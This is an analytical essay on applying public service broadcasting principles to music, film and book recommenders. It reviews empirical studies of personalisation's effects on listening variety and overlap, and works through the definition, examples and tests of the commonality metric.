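Elizabeth Jacka, an Australian media scholar, attacked the public service tradition in 2003. She thought its defenders relied on the idea that in a democracy, citizens reason together in a single public sphere and move towards agreement. Modern societies contain many groups with incompatible ideas of citizenship and of good television, and she saw no general reason to believe that public broadcasters serve them better than commercial media do.

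Jacka drew on Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus excludes somebody. Mouffe thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over what liberty and equality mean but accept each other's right to take part. On this view, an editor who picks songs to promote mutual understanding may hide real conflicts, because she will be tempted to choose a cheerful wedding song over one about police violence.

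The Finnish media scholar Kari Karppinen accepts much of Mouffe's theory but does not think it justifies leaving the media to the market. In 2007 he warned against a "naive pluralism" that treats any increase in variety as a gain. Even a thousand channels may not shift power if the same few companies decide which ones people notice. His warning counters Jacka's argument, but it also applies to diversity metrics. A recommender could raise its diversity score by suggesting folk dances from forty countries, without showing users anything that challenges them.

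Born has a reasonable defence against the charge of consensus, because she asks for both commonality and plurality, and people can hear the same song and disagree about it. For example, a music service in Belfast could avoid arguments by recommending neither Irish republican nor loyalist songs. Or it could recommend some of each to everybody, so that people on both sides knew what the other side sings, though they would probably dislike much of it. Both policies are compatible with commonality, but only the second would give Mouffe's adversaries something to argue about.

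That policy could make listeners less tolerant. This happened in Paluck's study in Congo, when a talk show encouraged listeners to discuss a soap opera about conflict. Mouffe's theory doesn't guarantee that people who hear their opponents' songs will become respectful adversaries, and editors in a tense city might have good reason to be cautious.

### National principles and global services

Public service principles developed within individual countries, each with a parliament, a public and a fairly clear idea of its minorities. Ferraro and colleagues reply that the principles also work across borders, and cite the European Broadcasting Union. But the Union's members mostly serve their own national publics. The example shows that many countries can hold the same principles, but it doesn't show that Spotify's users worldwide form a public to which anyone could apply them. Many of the largest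 platforms also come from the United States, where public broadcasting has always been marginal.

The most concrete difficulty is that under-representation depends on where the listener is. A Yoruba song will be new to most people in Cardiff but may be one that everyone in Ibadan grew up with. The categories that Ferraro and colleagues used in their tests, such as music from West Africa, make sense for an audience that mostly hears Western pop. Promoting West African music in Lagos would probably do little to broaden people's horizons, because most listeners there already know it.

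A service could address this by using different categories in each country. Streaming companies already know roughly where their users live, and they negotiate many music rights country by country. But they would have to decide whose list of minorities to follow. Some governments deny that a minority exists or discourage its language. A company that followed the official list would help hide that minority from everyone else, while one that wrote its own list would often be a foreign business deciding who counts as a people. A national broadcaster with real independence could make that decision with more authority, so the missing principle matters here too.

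Global services have an advantage over national broadcasters in reaching communities spread across several countries. Somali speakers live in Mogadishu, Cardiff and Minneapolis, and no single country's broadcaster serves them all. A global service could bring them the same new songs in the same week. The founders of public broadcasting could not have arranged intracultural communication on that scale, but it would not introduce the songs to people outside the Somali-speaking community.

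### One playlist, several standards

Even if the principles survive these objections, another standard might do the job better. Three rivals have serious support:

- Considered preferences are what users would want on reflection, as opposed to what they click on. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) modelled people who keep scrolling against their own better judgement, and showed that a platform can increase the time they spend while making them worse off.
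- Fairness to creators means that musicians from different groups receive a fair share of recommendations.
- User autonomy means that people understand why they see something and can change it.

Suppose Ben opens a list of ten songs labelled "Made for Ben". The first six are by male guitar bands he has listened to for years. The seventh and eighth are by women in similar bands. The last two are songs by Somali women that the service has sent to all its British users this week. Women recorded 40 per cent of the service's catalogue. When Ben joined, he told the service he wanted to learn about jazz. He cannot find out why any song is on the list or change any settings.

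| Standard | Judgement of the list | A change that would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted enjoyment | Good: Ben will probably play the first eight songs | Replace the Somali songs with more guitar bands |
| Public service principles | Fairly good: all British users meet two unfamiliar songs | Tell Ben that everyone has received them |
| Considered preferences | Poor: there is no jazz | Replace some guitar bands with jazz |
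| Fairness to creators | Poor: women's songs come last | Move some of them up |
| User autonomy | Poor: Ben gets no explanation or control | Explain the choices and add settings |

Women have four of the ten places, which matches their share of the catalogue. But listeners pay less attention to songs lower down, and with the position weights that NDCG uses, women receive only about 27 per cent of the attention. If the Somali songs moved up to second and third place, women's share of the attention would rise to 38 per cent, and everyone would be more likely to hear the shared songs. This change would serve both fairness to creators and the public service principles.

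Most fairness metrics average over users, so a service could recommend no women musicians to Ben and make up for it by recommending more of them to Carys. The women would get their fair share of recommendations overall, but Ben would still hear only men. Ferraro and colleagues object to this kind of compensation because they want the whole population to encounter the works.

Judging recommenders by users' considered preferences leaves a different gap. A service that asked each user what they would want on reflection would learn that Ben wants jazz and Amira wants something else, but it would find shared music only if many users happened to want it. The service might also ask, in line with Peacock's argument, what users want for the public as a whole. The standard could then support some common recommendations, but it would no longer be a rival to the public service principles.

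Autonomy works best as a limit on the other standards. It can't determine by itself what a service should recommend before Ben has changed any settings, and the service has to recommend something. Ferraro and colleagues mention controls that would make a recommender easier to understand and let users explore the catalogue in more varied ways. But Ben could use such a control to remove the shared songs permanently. Respecting his autonomy means letting him, but if most users do the same, little common experience remains.

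A service could leave the shared songs on by default and let anyone switch them off. Many people never change their settings, so most would still come across the songs. A defender of autonomy might object that this exploits people's inertia. That objection is fair if the service hides the switch, but much weaker if it marks the songs as shared, explains why they are there and puts the switch beside them.

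## Evidence on what personalised recommendation does to audiences

Adding shared songs to everyone's list makes most sense if personalised lists leave people with too little in common. Ferraro and colleagues expect personalised recommendations to have "cumulative effects" on whole societies, and their proposal is appealing partly because of a worry that these effects separate listeners and narrow what each of them hears. Researchers have tested for these effects in music and podcasts, and their results seem to contradict one another, partly because they measured different things.

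### Variety for one person, variety for everyone, and overlap

Individual variety is the range of works one person plays. Total variety is the range all users play between them. Overlap is how much of what people play is the same. Suppose Amira, Ben, Carys and Dev each play one artist, and a recommender then leads each of them to play two. The letters in the table stand for artists.

| What Amira, Ben, Carys and Dev play | Artists per person | Different artists in total | Pairs with an artist in common |
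|---|---|---|---|
| Before: A, B, C, D | 1 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| The same two for all: AB, AB, AB, AB | 2 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| One shared addition: AE, BE, CE, DE | 2 | 5 | 6 of 6 |
| A different addition for each: AE, BF, CG, DH | 2 | 8 | 0 of 6 |

Individual variety doubles in all three cases, but total variety can halve or double, and overlap can be complete or absent. Individual variety can also fall while total variety rises. If all four people began with A and B, and personalisation left each with a different single artist, total variety would rise from 2 to 4 and overlap would disappear. Ferraro and colleagues want something like the row with one shared addition, where artist E belongs to a category that editors have chosen.

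### The iTunes plug-in

An early study by Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, found evidence against the worry that personalised recommendation fragments audiences. They studied a free add-on for Apple's iTunes music player that suggested music by the six artists most similar to the one playing. Its website also let users look through the play histories of people with similar libraries.

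Most companies only have data on their customers from after recommendations began to influence them. This add-on copied each new user's iTunes history, including the date each song was added, so the researchers could see what people had chosen before they received recommendations. They compared people who joined in March 2007 with people who had not yet received recommendations because they joined in May or later. After matching the two groups on library size and past downloads, they had 858 users in each.

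In the group with the add-on, the share of pairs of users whose newly added songs had at least one artist in common rose from 24 per cent in January–February to 46 per cent in March–April. In the other group it stayed at about 20 per cent. Users with the add-on also explored more artists each, and the number of different artists they added as a group rose from 9,709 to 13,741. Overlap between users, artists per user and artists across the group all rose, as in the row with one shared addition.

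Part of this effect arose because users with the add-on added more songs, up from 97,226 to 173,088, and people who add more songs are more likely to have an artist in common. To correct for this, Hosanagar and colleagues drew random samples of the later songs, equal in number to the earlier ones. The share of connected pairs still rose from 24 to 35 per cent, so a little under half of the original effect came from a change in what people chose. They also sorted users into five groups by taste and found that people in different groups moved closer together, which counts against the idea that jazz fans and classical fans were growing further apart.

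People chose whether to install the add-on, so they may have done so just when their interest in music was growing. Hosanagar and colleagues answer this well by showing that when part of the comparison group joined in May, its members moved closer together too. A bigger problem is that about half of the March group uninstalled the add-on before the study ended, and the main results exclude them. When the researchers replaced the missing users with people who had no recommendations, the extra rise in connected pairs shrank from 23 percentage points to 11, or to 4 with the number of songs held equal.

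The add-on was also barely personalised by later standards. Everyone playing the same artist saw the same six suggestions, whatever else they liked, so it is not surprising that they ended up with more in common.

### The podcast experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses a cleaner test, which Spotify ran in 2019. For two weeks, 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on the service, saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. Spotify had sorted its users into groups, and users in half of the groups got podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their musical tastes and demographic details. The others got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own age, gender and country.

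Personalised recommendations on Spotify raised the share of users who tried a podcast from 4.8 to about 6.5 per cent, and increased streams per user by 29 per cent. But each person's listening in the personalised group was less varied and overlapped less with other people's. Bengani and colleagues describe the second result as a rise in variety across all users. Holtz and colleagues measured how far each listener's mix of categories lay from the average mix, and the increase of almost 6 per cent in that distance means that listeners had less in common. Total variety also rose, because streams were less concentrated on the most popular podcasts.

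The drop in individual variety is less impressive than it looks. Holtz and colleagues measured variety as the Shannon entropy of each person's listening across 13 category labels, such as comedy and true crime. Entropy is 0 when all the listening falls in one category and 0.69 when it is divided equally between two. The average among listeners fell from 0.62 to about 0.55. But people who tried podcasts at all played only about 1.6 on average during the test, and a single podcast with two labels scores 0.69. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the neural network recommending more podcasts with fewer labels, which Holtz and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out.

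The fall in overlap is more convincing, and it is expected. If Ben and thousands of other men his age see the same ten podcasts, and Spotify then gives each of them his own list, their listening will overlap less.

### Personalised compared with what?

The add-on increased overlap and the podcast recommendations reduced it, but the two studies used different baselines. Hosanagar and colleagues compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared personal recommendations with a list of popular podcasts shown to many people. Holtz and colleagues also describe Lee and Hosanagar's (2019) randomised experiment on sales, which also compared recommendations with none.

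| Study | Compared with | Individual variety | Total variety | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosanagar and colleagues | No recommendations | Up | Up | Up |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Unchanged or up | Down | Probably up |
| Holtz and colleagues | A popular list for each demographic group | Down | Up | Down |

The same recommender can bring people together or separate them, depending on how they found music before. If they relied on friends, shops and radio, a recommender that points many of them to the same artists can give them more music in common. People who already share a list can only drift apart when it becomes personal. So it is wrong to claim that personalisation separates people in general, or to treat the iTunes result as proof that it doesn't.

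The podcast comparison is more relevant to the proposal, because Ferraro and colleagues want services to replace some personal picks with shared works. It suggests that sharing a list does give people more in common, but fewer people tried the popular podcasts than the personalised ones. It doesn't show what would happen with a list of unfamiliar works, such as Somali pop, which would lack the advantage that hits have.

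None of these researchers measured commonality as Ferraro and colleagues define it. Two iTunes users counted as connected if both had added a song by the same artist, however popular that artist was. This overlap could rise every year even if no user heard any music from West Africa.

The results may also differ for books and films. Hosanagar and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to books. One reason is that a listener can get through more songs in a week than most people read novels in a year, so two readers have far fewer chances to choose the same title.

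### What listening logs can and cannot show

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) draws on much more data, some 70 billion plays by over 100 million users in July 2019, but includes no experiment on variety. The researchers used software that places songs close together if people often put them on the same playlists, because most measures of variety treat two Beatles songs as no more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant. The software represents each song as a list of 40 numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. A user's score is the average similarity between the songs they played and the average of those songs, so lower scores mean more varied listening. Someone who plays only one song scores 1, and someone who divides their time evenly between two songs at right angles to each other scores 0.71.

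A study of Spotify users compared what they chose themselves, through searches and their own or other people's playlists, with what Spotify chose for them. For the vast majority of users, Spotify's choices were less varied. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also moved towards their own collections and away from Spotify's selections.

Anderson and colleagues are careful to say that their evidence, though suggestive, does not show that recommenders narrow taste. Suppose Dev plays calm piano music on one of Spotify's automatic radio stations while he works, and searches for all kinds of songs in the evening. The log will show that his recommended listening is narrow. Without the station, he might have made a piano playlist of his own, in which case the station changed nothing, or he might have grown tired of piano and tried jazz, in which case it narrowed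 his taste. The log is the same in both cases, and data from a hundred million more users like Dev would not help to tell them apart.

The change over time has the same problem. A new friend might lead Dev to search for cumbia and listen to the radio less. He would then play fewer recommendations because his taste had widened, rather than the reverse. The category of Spotify's choices also includes charts and playlists by human editors, so it doesn't isolate personalisation.

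Anderson and colleagues ran a week-long experiment that varied how Spotify ranked songs in playlists such as "All Out 80s" for 540,000 users of the free service. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's past listening, instead of by popularity, raised plays by 26 per cent among people with narrow tastes and by 10 per cent among people with broad ones. The researchers counted plays and skips but did not test whether anyone's taste became narrower. The result shows why a company that judges its recommender by weekly plays would favour songs similar to a user's past listening.

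Spotify might have a commercial reason to broaden its users' tastes. Among equally active users of the free service, those with broad tastes were up to 35 percentage points more likely to become subscribers within a year. This doesn't establish that broadening people's tastes would make them subscribe, because keen music lovers may both listen widely and be willing to pay.

### Twelve weeks of unfamiliar music

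Researchers can also learn little from logs about what people think of the music. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people in Portugal, Italy and Spain who did not regularly listen to electronic music. After four weeks without any intervention, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half heard a different genre of electronic music each day, 20 in all, and the other half heard only trance, a fast dance style. They completed the final questionnaire four weeks later. The analysis covers the 94 people who took part often enough.

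Varied music made people more curious. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened a playlist with the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group, although the varied group seemed to like its music slightly less. Some people even looked up music from sessions that most of the group had disliked, an interest that a service would miss if it dropped whatever listeners rated badly.

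The effect on attitudes was much weaker than suggested by the paper's abstract, which highlights the role of diversity in making people more open to electronic music. Just after the four weeks of mixes, participants as a whole said they were willing to listen to it more often, but a month later the increase was no longer statistically significant. At the end, Porcaro and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, either in openness or in a timed test of unconscious associations with the genre. Many participants had said at the start that they would listen to an hour of it twice a week, which left little room for an increase.

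The varied group did gain knowledge. At first 79 per cent of its members rejected the idea that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, but afterwards only about half did. The trance group's answers hardly changed. The varied group may have overcorrected, but its members had learned that the genre was broader than they thought. This is closer to a better understanding of other people's culture, the benefit that the 2024 paper *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* attributes to the arts, than to a change in feelings.

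The experiment comes close to what Ferraro and colleagues propose, because everyone in a group heard the same unfamiliar mixes. But participants listened alone, and Porcaro and colleagues paid them to hear each mix to the end, whereas subscribers can skip. The researchers also did not test whether hearing the same music affected relations between people.

### Effects over years and across societies

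The claims that matter most to the proposal concern whole populations over many years, but no experiment described here lasted longer than twelve weeks. The short-term effects mostly faded. After Spotify's podcast test ended, the differences between the two groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. This is mildly reassuring, but a two-week test is a poor guide to the effects of a decade of recommendations. Later that May, Spotify gave the personalised row to everybody, leaving no untreated group for comparison.

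Tests this short could easily miss slow effects. Samsun Knight, in an article on a cultural economics website, argues that enjoyment of a style often depends on how familiar the listener already is with it. A skip may therefore mean either that the music is bad or that the listener has not heard enough of it yet. A platform that judges the results too soon will recommend too little unfamiliar music, even if it fully understands how familiarity works. Knight's argument is close to Jauss's view of novels, but in a form that a streaming service could test.

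Some researchers study longer-term effects by simulating users and letting a recommender learn from their choices over many rounds. In the studies that Porcaro and colleagues review, this often makes users more alike or concentrates their choices on fewer items. If that is right, the main danger is that everyone ends up with the same hits, and the proposal's call for diversity is more urgent than its call for shared experience. But the results depend on assumptions about how people respond to suggestions, and Porcaro and colleagues report concerns that these assumptions vary widely and are often unclear.

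Even a ten-year experiment on individuals would miss part of the effect of personalisation. If Spotify personalised Ben's music but not Amira's, Ben might still play her his discoveries, which would make the personalised and unpersonalised groups look more alike than if they had no contact. Musicians would write for both groups, so any influence of personalisation on what they write would reach both and cancel out in the comparison.

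The data in these studies, from 2007, 2019 and 2022, also predate the spread of AI-generated songs on streaming services. Users could overlap because they all chose from one catalogue. If a service generated new songs for each listener, total variety would increase greatly, but no two people would hear the same song. They might still share genres, so a measure that counts categories, as the commonality metric does, could fail to detect that they no longer had any songs in common.

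Several of the proposal's claims therefore remain untested: that years of personalisation change what a society knows and likes, that people who share fewer works understand one another less, and that recommending unfamiliar works to everyone would help. The case for a new standard does not depend on the first claim. Hosanagar and colleagues point out that designers do not aim for commonality, so any effect their systems have on it is incidental. A society that values shared culture has reason to measure it even if current systems happen to support it.

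A service could test the last claim by randomising places instead of people, as Paluck did with communities in Rwanda. It could choose 40 towns, send every listener in 20 of them some of the same unfamiliar songs for a year, and ask residents of all 40 which songs they recognise and whether they have discussed them with anyone. This would capture conversations between neighbours, which an experiment on individuals tends to obscure. It would not show how songwriters respond, because they would still be writing for all 40 towns.

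## The commonality metric: definition, example and tests

A year-long trial across 40 towns would be slow and expensive, and engineers often need to compare two versions of a recommender within days. Ferraro and colleagues designed the commonality metric for these quick comparisons. A computer can calculate it from the lists a system produces, a record of which works belong to each category that editors have chosen, and an assumption about how far down a list people read. The metric is cheap because it requires no listener survey, but it measures only what a service puts in front of people.

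### One user's familiarity with one category

The calculation starts with all the films in the catalogue that belong to a category, such as films by women. Recall here is the share of those films that appear in a user's list by a given rank, whether or not the user would like them. Accuracy tests calculate recall from the user's own favourites instead. If the category contains two films and the first item in Amira's list is one of them, her recall after that item is 1/2.

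The service cannot know where Amira will stop reading, so the metric uses a model from research on search results. In this model, a user who has looked at one item goes on to the next with probability γ (gamma) and otherwise stops. The chance of stopping at rank *k* is therefore (1 − γ)γ^(*k*−1). A higher γ means a more patient user. On a long list, a user looks at an average of 1/(1 − γ) items, which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9.

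Amira's familiarity with the category is her expected recall, which is her recall at each rank multiplied by the chance that she stops there, summed over all ranks. The table shows this calculation for two lists of four films, with γ = 0.5 and a category of two films.

| Rank | Chance of stopping | Recall if the two films are at ranks 1 and 2 | Contribution | Recall if they are at ranks 2 and 4 | Contribution |
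|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Familiarity | | | 0.6875 | | 0.25 |

The metric then uses this number as the probability that Amira is familiar with the category. This is a loose use of "probability", because someone who has certainly seen one of the two films would be given an even chance of knowing the category. Familiarity scores for large categories are also very low. With γ = 0.9 a user sees ten films on average, so if the catalogue has 200 films by women, even a list made up entirely of them would give a familiarity of at most 10/200, or 5 per cent.

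### From one user to everybody

A system's commonality for a category is the product of all its users' familiarities with that category. Suppose the category contains two films, and two systems each serve the same two users, Amira and Ben. System 1 recommends both films to Amira, at ranks 1 and 2, and neither to Ben. System 2 recommends both films to both users, at ranks 2 and 4.

| | Amira's familiarity | Ben's familiarity | Mean | Commonality |
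|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.6875 × 0 = 0 |
| System 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |

System 1 has the higher mean even though Ben sees nothing from the category, while System 2 has the higher commonality because both users see something. For any fixed total, a product is highest when everyone has the same amount. For example, 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, but 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09. Doubling any user's familiarity doubles the product, and 0.01 is much easier to double than 0.4, so engineers who want a higher score have a reason to start with the users who have seen least. Economists use the same kind of product, called Nash welfare, to judge how fairly goods are divided.

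Ferraro and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that all users become familiar with the category. This interpretation is correct only if one user's familiarity has no effect on another's. If Amira tells Ben about a film, they have more in common than the metric captures, and such conversations are much of the reason for wanting a common culture.

The product also becomes extremely small. If each of ten users has a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is about 0.001. With the 6,040 users in the film data, it would have about 1,800 zeros after the decimal point, and ordinary software would round it to zero. The researchers therefore use its logarithm, which replaces the multiplication with addition and ranks systems in the same order.

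Raw commonality is not useful for comparing services of different sizes, because adding users nearly always lowers it. The geometric mean, which is the *m*th root of the product for *m* users, avoids this problem. It would be 0.5 in both of these cases.

### Several categories at once

Editors will usually promote more than one category. In 2022 Ferraro and colleagues calculated commonality for each category and took the mean, but they warned that one category could have an exponentially larger value than the others and dominate the result. The longer paper replaced the mean with a Borda count, a method used in elections. It ranks the systems within each category, gives the best system 1 point, the next 2 points and so on, and then adds up each system's points. The system with the lowest total ranks first overall.

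In this invented example, West African film is a small category with high scores, while the other two are large categories with very low ones.

| System | West African films | Films by women | Films not in English | Mean | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.133 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.034 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.067 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

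A ranks best by the mean and B ranks worst. The Borda count reverses this order because B does best in two of the three categories. This method fixes the problem with the mean, and editors can still give extra weight to a category they consider more important.

Borda points ignore the size of the differences between systems. B would get the same points if its score for West African films fell from 0.10 to almost zero. The points also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose system D beats system E in two of three categories, so D wins with 4 points to E's 5, since fewer points are better. If two weaker systems join and rank between E and D in the third category, D has 6 points and E still has 5, so E wins although neither has changed. A Borda count can therefore help a company choose between versions of its own recommender, but a regulator could not use it to set a minimum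 and would need the commonality of each category separately.

### What fairness, diversity and novelty metrics measure instead

Most other metrics average users' scores, whereas commonality multiplies them. One fairness metric differs less from commonality in this respect. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the categories' shares of a user's list are from equal. With two categories, the divergence is 0 when each makes up half the list and about 0.51 when the shares are 90 and 10 per cent.

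Developers average this KL divergence over users. Because the divergence contains a logarithm, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, ranking systems by their average divergence is the same as ranking them by the product of all users' shares in all categories. If any user receives nothing from a category, the divergence is infinite and commonality is zero.

A category's share of a list differs from its recall, which is the proportion of the category's films that the list contains. Suppose a catalogue has 200 films by women and 10 from West Africa, with no film in both groups. A list with five of each has equal shares, but it contains half of the West African films and only 2.5 per cent of the films by women. A list with one of each also has equal shares, if we ignore their positions. KL divergence therefore measures whether the categories are balanced, but not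 how much of either one the user could get to know.

Intra-list distance can fall when familiarity rises. Suppose a list has four films from four different categories, one of them West African cinema. All six pairs differ, so the distance is 6/6. Replacing one of the other three films with a second West African film lowers the distance to 5/6, though the user now sees more West African cinema.

Expected profile distance, a novelty metric, compares recommended items with items the user has already liked and gives no extra weight to the categories editors chose.

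### Tests on films, music and books

The commonality metric is worth having only if it leads to different choices from existing metrics. In 2022 Ferraro and colleagues tested whether it does, using about twenty recommenders on the MovieLens film data. The longer paper repeated the test with films and added music from Last.fm, which records what people listen to, and books from LibraryThing, where readers catalogue and rate them.

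| Data | Users | Works | Categories that the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,040 | About 3,900 films | Female directors; 11 regions outside the West; films not in English; independent, LGBT and transgender films |
| Last.fm | 18,711 | 28,341 items, 2,712 of them in a category | Female and non-binary artists; 8 regions outside the West |
| LibraryThing | 7,279 | 37,232 books, 8,171 of them in a category | Female, LGBT and independent; Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East; environment; multicultural and race |

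The Last.fm figures come from a larger dataset of 120,000 users and over two billion plays. The researchers kept only the data from 2013–2020 and removed every item with fewer than fifteen listeners and every listener with fewer than fifteen items. This is normal practice, because recommenders learn little from sparse records. But it is awkward for a test about neglected culture, because it removes the most neglected music.

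The researchers ranked the recommenders by commonality and by each existing metric, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau). This is the share of recommender pairs that two rankings place in the same order, minus the share they place in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In the 2022 test, τ between commonality and NDCG, the accuracy metric that gives more weight to the top of the list, was −0.45, so the two metrics ranked roughly 72 per cent of system pairs in opposite orders. The most accurate system, a form of matrix factorisation, had very low commonality. A system that put films in random order was the least accurate but had far higher commonality. Listing the most popular films first gave the best results for female directors and North African films, while random order was best for most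 other categories.

This makes sense if personalised systems recommend West African films mainly to people who seem likely to enjoy them, so that everyone else's scores are close to zero. A random order gives everyone a few of these films. Ferraro and colleagues concluded that choosing the most accurate of the existing systems would work against commonality.

The results in the longer paper support a weaker conclusion.

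| Metric | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG (accuracy) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence (fairness) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Disparate exposure (fairness) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Expected intra-list distance | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Expected profile distance | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Commonality conflicted with accuracy less for films than it did in the 2022 paper, and not at all for books. For music, the more accurate systems tended to have higher commonality. The two papers used the same film data, so the switch from the mean to the Borda count probably explains much of the change for films. The music test involved only twelve systems, ten of which came from five methods each trained in two ways, so the positive result may not hold for other systems. But a designer can't assume that making a recommender more accurate will always reduce what its users have in common.

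### Would intra-list distance do the job?

The high correlations with intra-list distance weaken the claim that commonality captures something new. A τ of 0.73 to 0.85 means that the two metrics rank two systems in the same order roughly nine times in ten. The correlation stayed high when the researchers removed works from the largest category, to imitate editors who promote only some of it, and when they cut the categories to similar sizes. Companies that already measure intra-list distance could reasonably ask what they would gain from a second metric that needs editors, labels and a theory of citizenship.

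In response, the longer paper notes that the correlations vary between films, music and books and are well short of perfect. It also explains why the metrics agree. Intra-list and profile distance reflect the average exposure of promoted works, while commonality requires exposure for everyone at once. The metrics may also agree partly because a system that recommends from a wide range of its catalogue will produce varied lists and reach neglected works more often.

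Commonality was therefore partly redundant for choosing among these recommenders, but that does not make it redundant as a target for optimisation. Engineers could raise intra-list distance by mixing genres of music by American men, which would not increase users' familiarity with West African music or female artists. Two metrics can give similar rankings of systems designed for neither purpose, then diverge once someone optimises for one of them. A good test would be to tune a recommender for intra-list distance alone and measure how much its commonality rises. If it rose nearly as much as it does when tuned for directly, most of the case for a separate metric would disappear.

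### Missing labels and samples of users

A metric that depends on categories needs to work when some labels are missing, because public databases are often incomplete. The researchers removed more and more category labels and checked whether the ranking of systems by commonality changed. It changed slightly, and less than the rankings by most of the fairness, diversity and novelty metrics. The ranking by KL divergence also changed little. The accuracy metrics were unaffected because they don't use the labels.

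The longer paper's reason is that missing labels lower recall equally for all systems. Real gaps may be less even, since a famous Nigerian singer is more likely to have a complete database entry than an obscure one. If the obscure singer's labels are missing, a recommender that promotes only the famous singer would get full credit, while one that promotes both would not.

Developers usually test a system on a sample of its users, so the researchers also recalculated the rankings from random samples of 10 to 90 per cent of them. Earlier work on accuracy metrics had found the geometric mean more robust to sampling than the ordinary mean, which suggested that commonality would be robust too. But a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If one user among 6,040 receives nothing from a category, a 10 per cent sample will leave that person out nine times in ten, and the service will appear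 to have reached everyone.

### Mixing promoted works into personal lists

The longer paper also tries out a simple way to raise commonality without building a new recommender. It works on the lists that an existing system has already produced:

1. The system ranks the whole catalogue for Ben in the usual way.
2. A program makes a second list from the promoted categories. It goes round the categories in turn and takes the work in each that Ben's own ranking places highest.
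3. For each place in the final list, the program chooses at random. With probability *p* it takes the next item from the personal ranking, and otherwise the next item from the promoted list.

If *p* is 1, Ben gets his ordinary recommendations, and if *p* is 0, he gets promoted works first. The program counts a work towards every category it belongs to. For example, a French-language film by a Senegalese woman would fill the turns for female directors, West Africa and films not in English. This saves space but favours works in many categories over works in one.

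In tests on films, this interleaving raised commonality, and NDCG fell smoothly as the share of promoted films grew. The more accurate systems usually remained more accurate at any given level of commonality, so a company could use the method without replacing its recommender. The paper presents interleaving as a proof of concept and predicts that more sophisticated methods will lose less accuracy.

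The loss in NDCG depends on how many promoted films appear and how high they rank. Suppose Ben's top five films are all favourites, for an NDCG of 1, and the promoted films are not. If *p* is 0.8, promoted films take a fifth of the places on average, and his expected NDCG is 0.8. A single promoted film in fifth place lowers NDCG to 0.87, while one in first place lowers it to 0.66, a loss about 2.6 times as large.

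Whether first place justifies the extra loss depends on Ben's patience. With γ = 0.5, he is sixteen times as likely to see a film in first place as in fifth, which justifies the loss. Fifth place is the better choice with γ = 0.9, because he is then only about one and a half times as likely to see the film in first place. A service could estimate his patience from its logs, and the estimate would probably differ between a playlist that plays automatically and a page of film posters.

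NDCG is also an unreliable guide to how much Ben would mind interleaving. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, criticise their field for relying on tests with old data, since gains in those tests often bring no benefit to users or businesses. Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for more accurate predictions but never deployed the winning solution. NDCG could overstate the harm of interleaving, because it counts a film that Ben has never rated as a failure even if he would have loved it. It could also understate the harm, because old ratings cannot show whether interleaving would make him cancel his subscription.

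The metric does not penalize recommendations that people dislike. In its model of reading, people are equally likely to continue down the list whether or not they like what they see. Without a second measure such as NDCG, the highest-scoring list would contain only promoted works.

### Familiar with the same category through different works

The most serious limitation is that commonality does not measure whether users are recommended the same films. In the earlier example, the category has two films and each list has four. If Amira and Ben both have the first film at rank 1 and neither has the second, each has a familiarity of about 0.47 and commonality is 0.22. If Amira has only the first film, at rank 1, and Ben has only the second, also at rank 1, commonality is still 0.22, though they have no film from the category in common.

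This also affects the result for random order. A service that shuffles its catalogue separately for each user will show nearly everyone something from most categories, but two users will rarely see the same work. Interleaving has a milder version of this problem because it uses each user's ranking to choose which works to promote. Ben might get a West African crime film and Amira a West African romance. Commonality would rise, even though the promoted part of their lists would be as personal as the rest.

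Two people's familiarity with a category guarantees that they have seen some of the same films only when it is high. If they have each seen more than half of the films in a category, they must have at least one in common. If they have each seen 10 of 200, they may well have none in common. Most categories in these tests were probably far too large for users to see half the films in one list.

Some researchers measure overlap directly. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates what happens when users rely more and more on recommendations, and it measures overlap with the Jaccard index. This is the number of items two users share divided by the number of different items they have between them, averaged over all pairs of users. If Amira and Ben each have four films and share one, they have seven different films between them, so their index is 1/7, or 0.14. If they share none, it is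 0, whereas commonality treats the two cases as equal.

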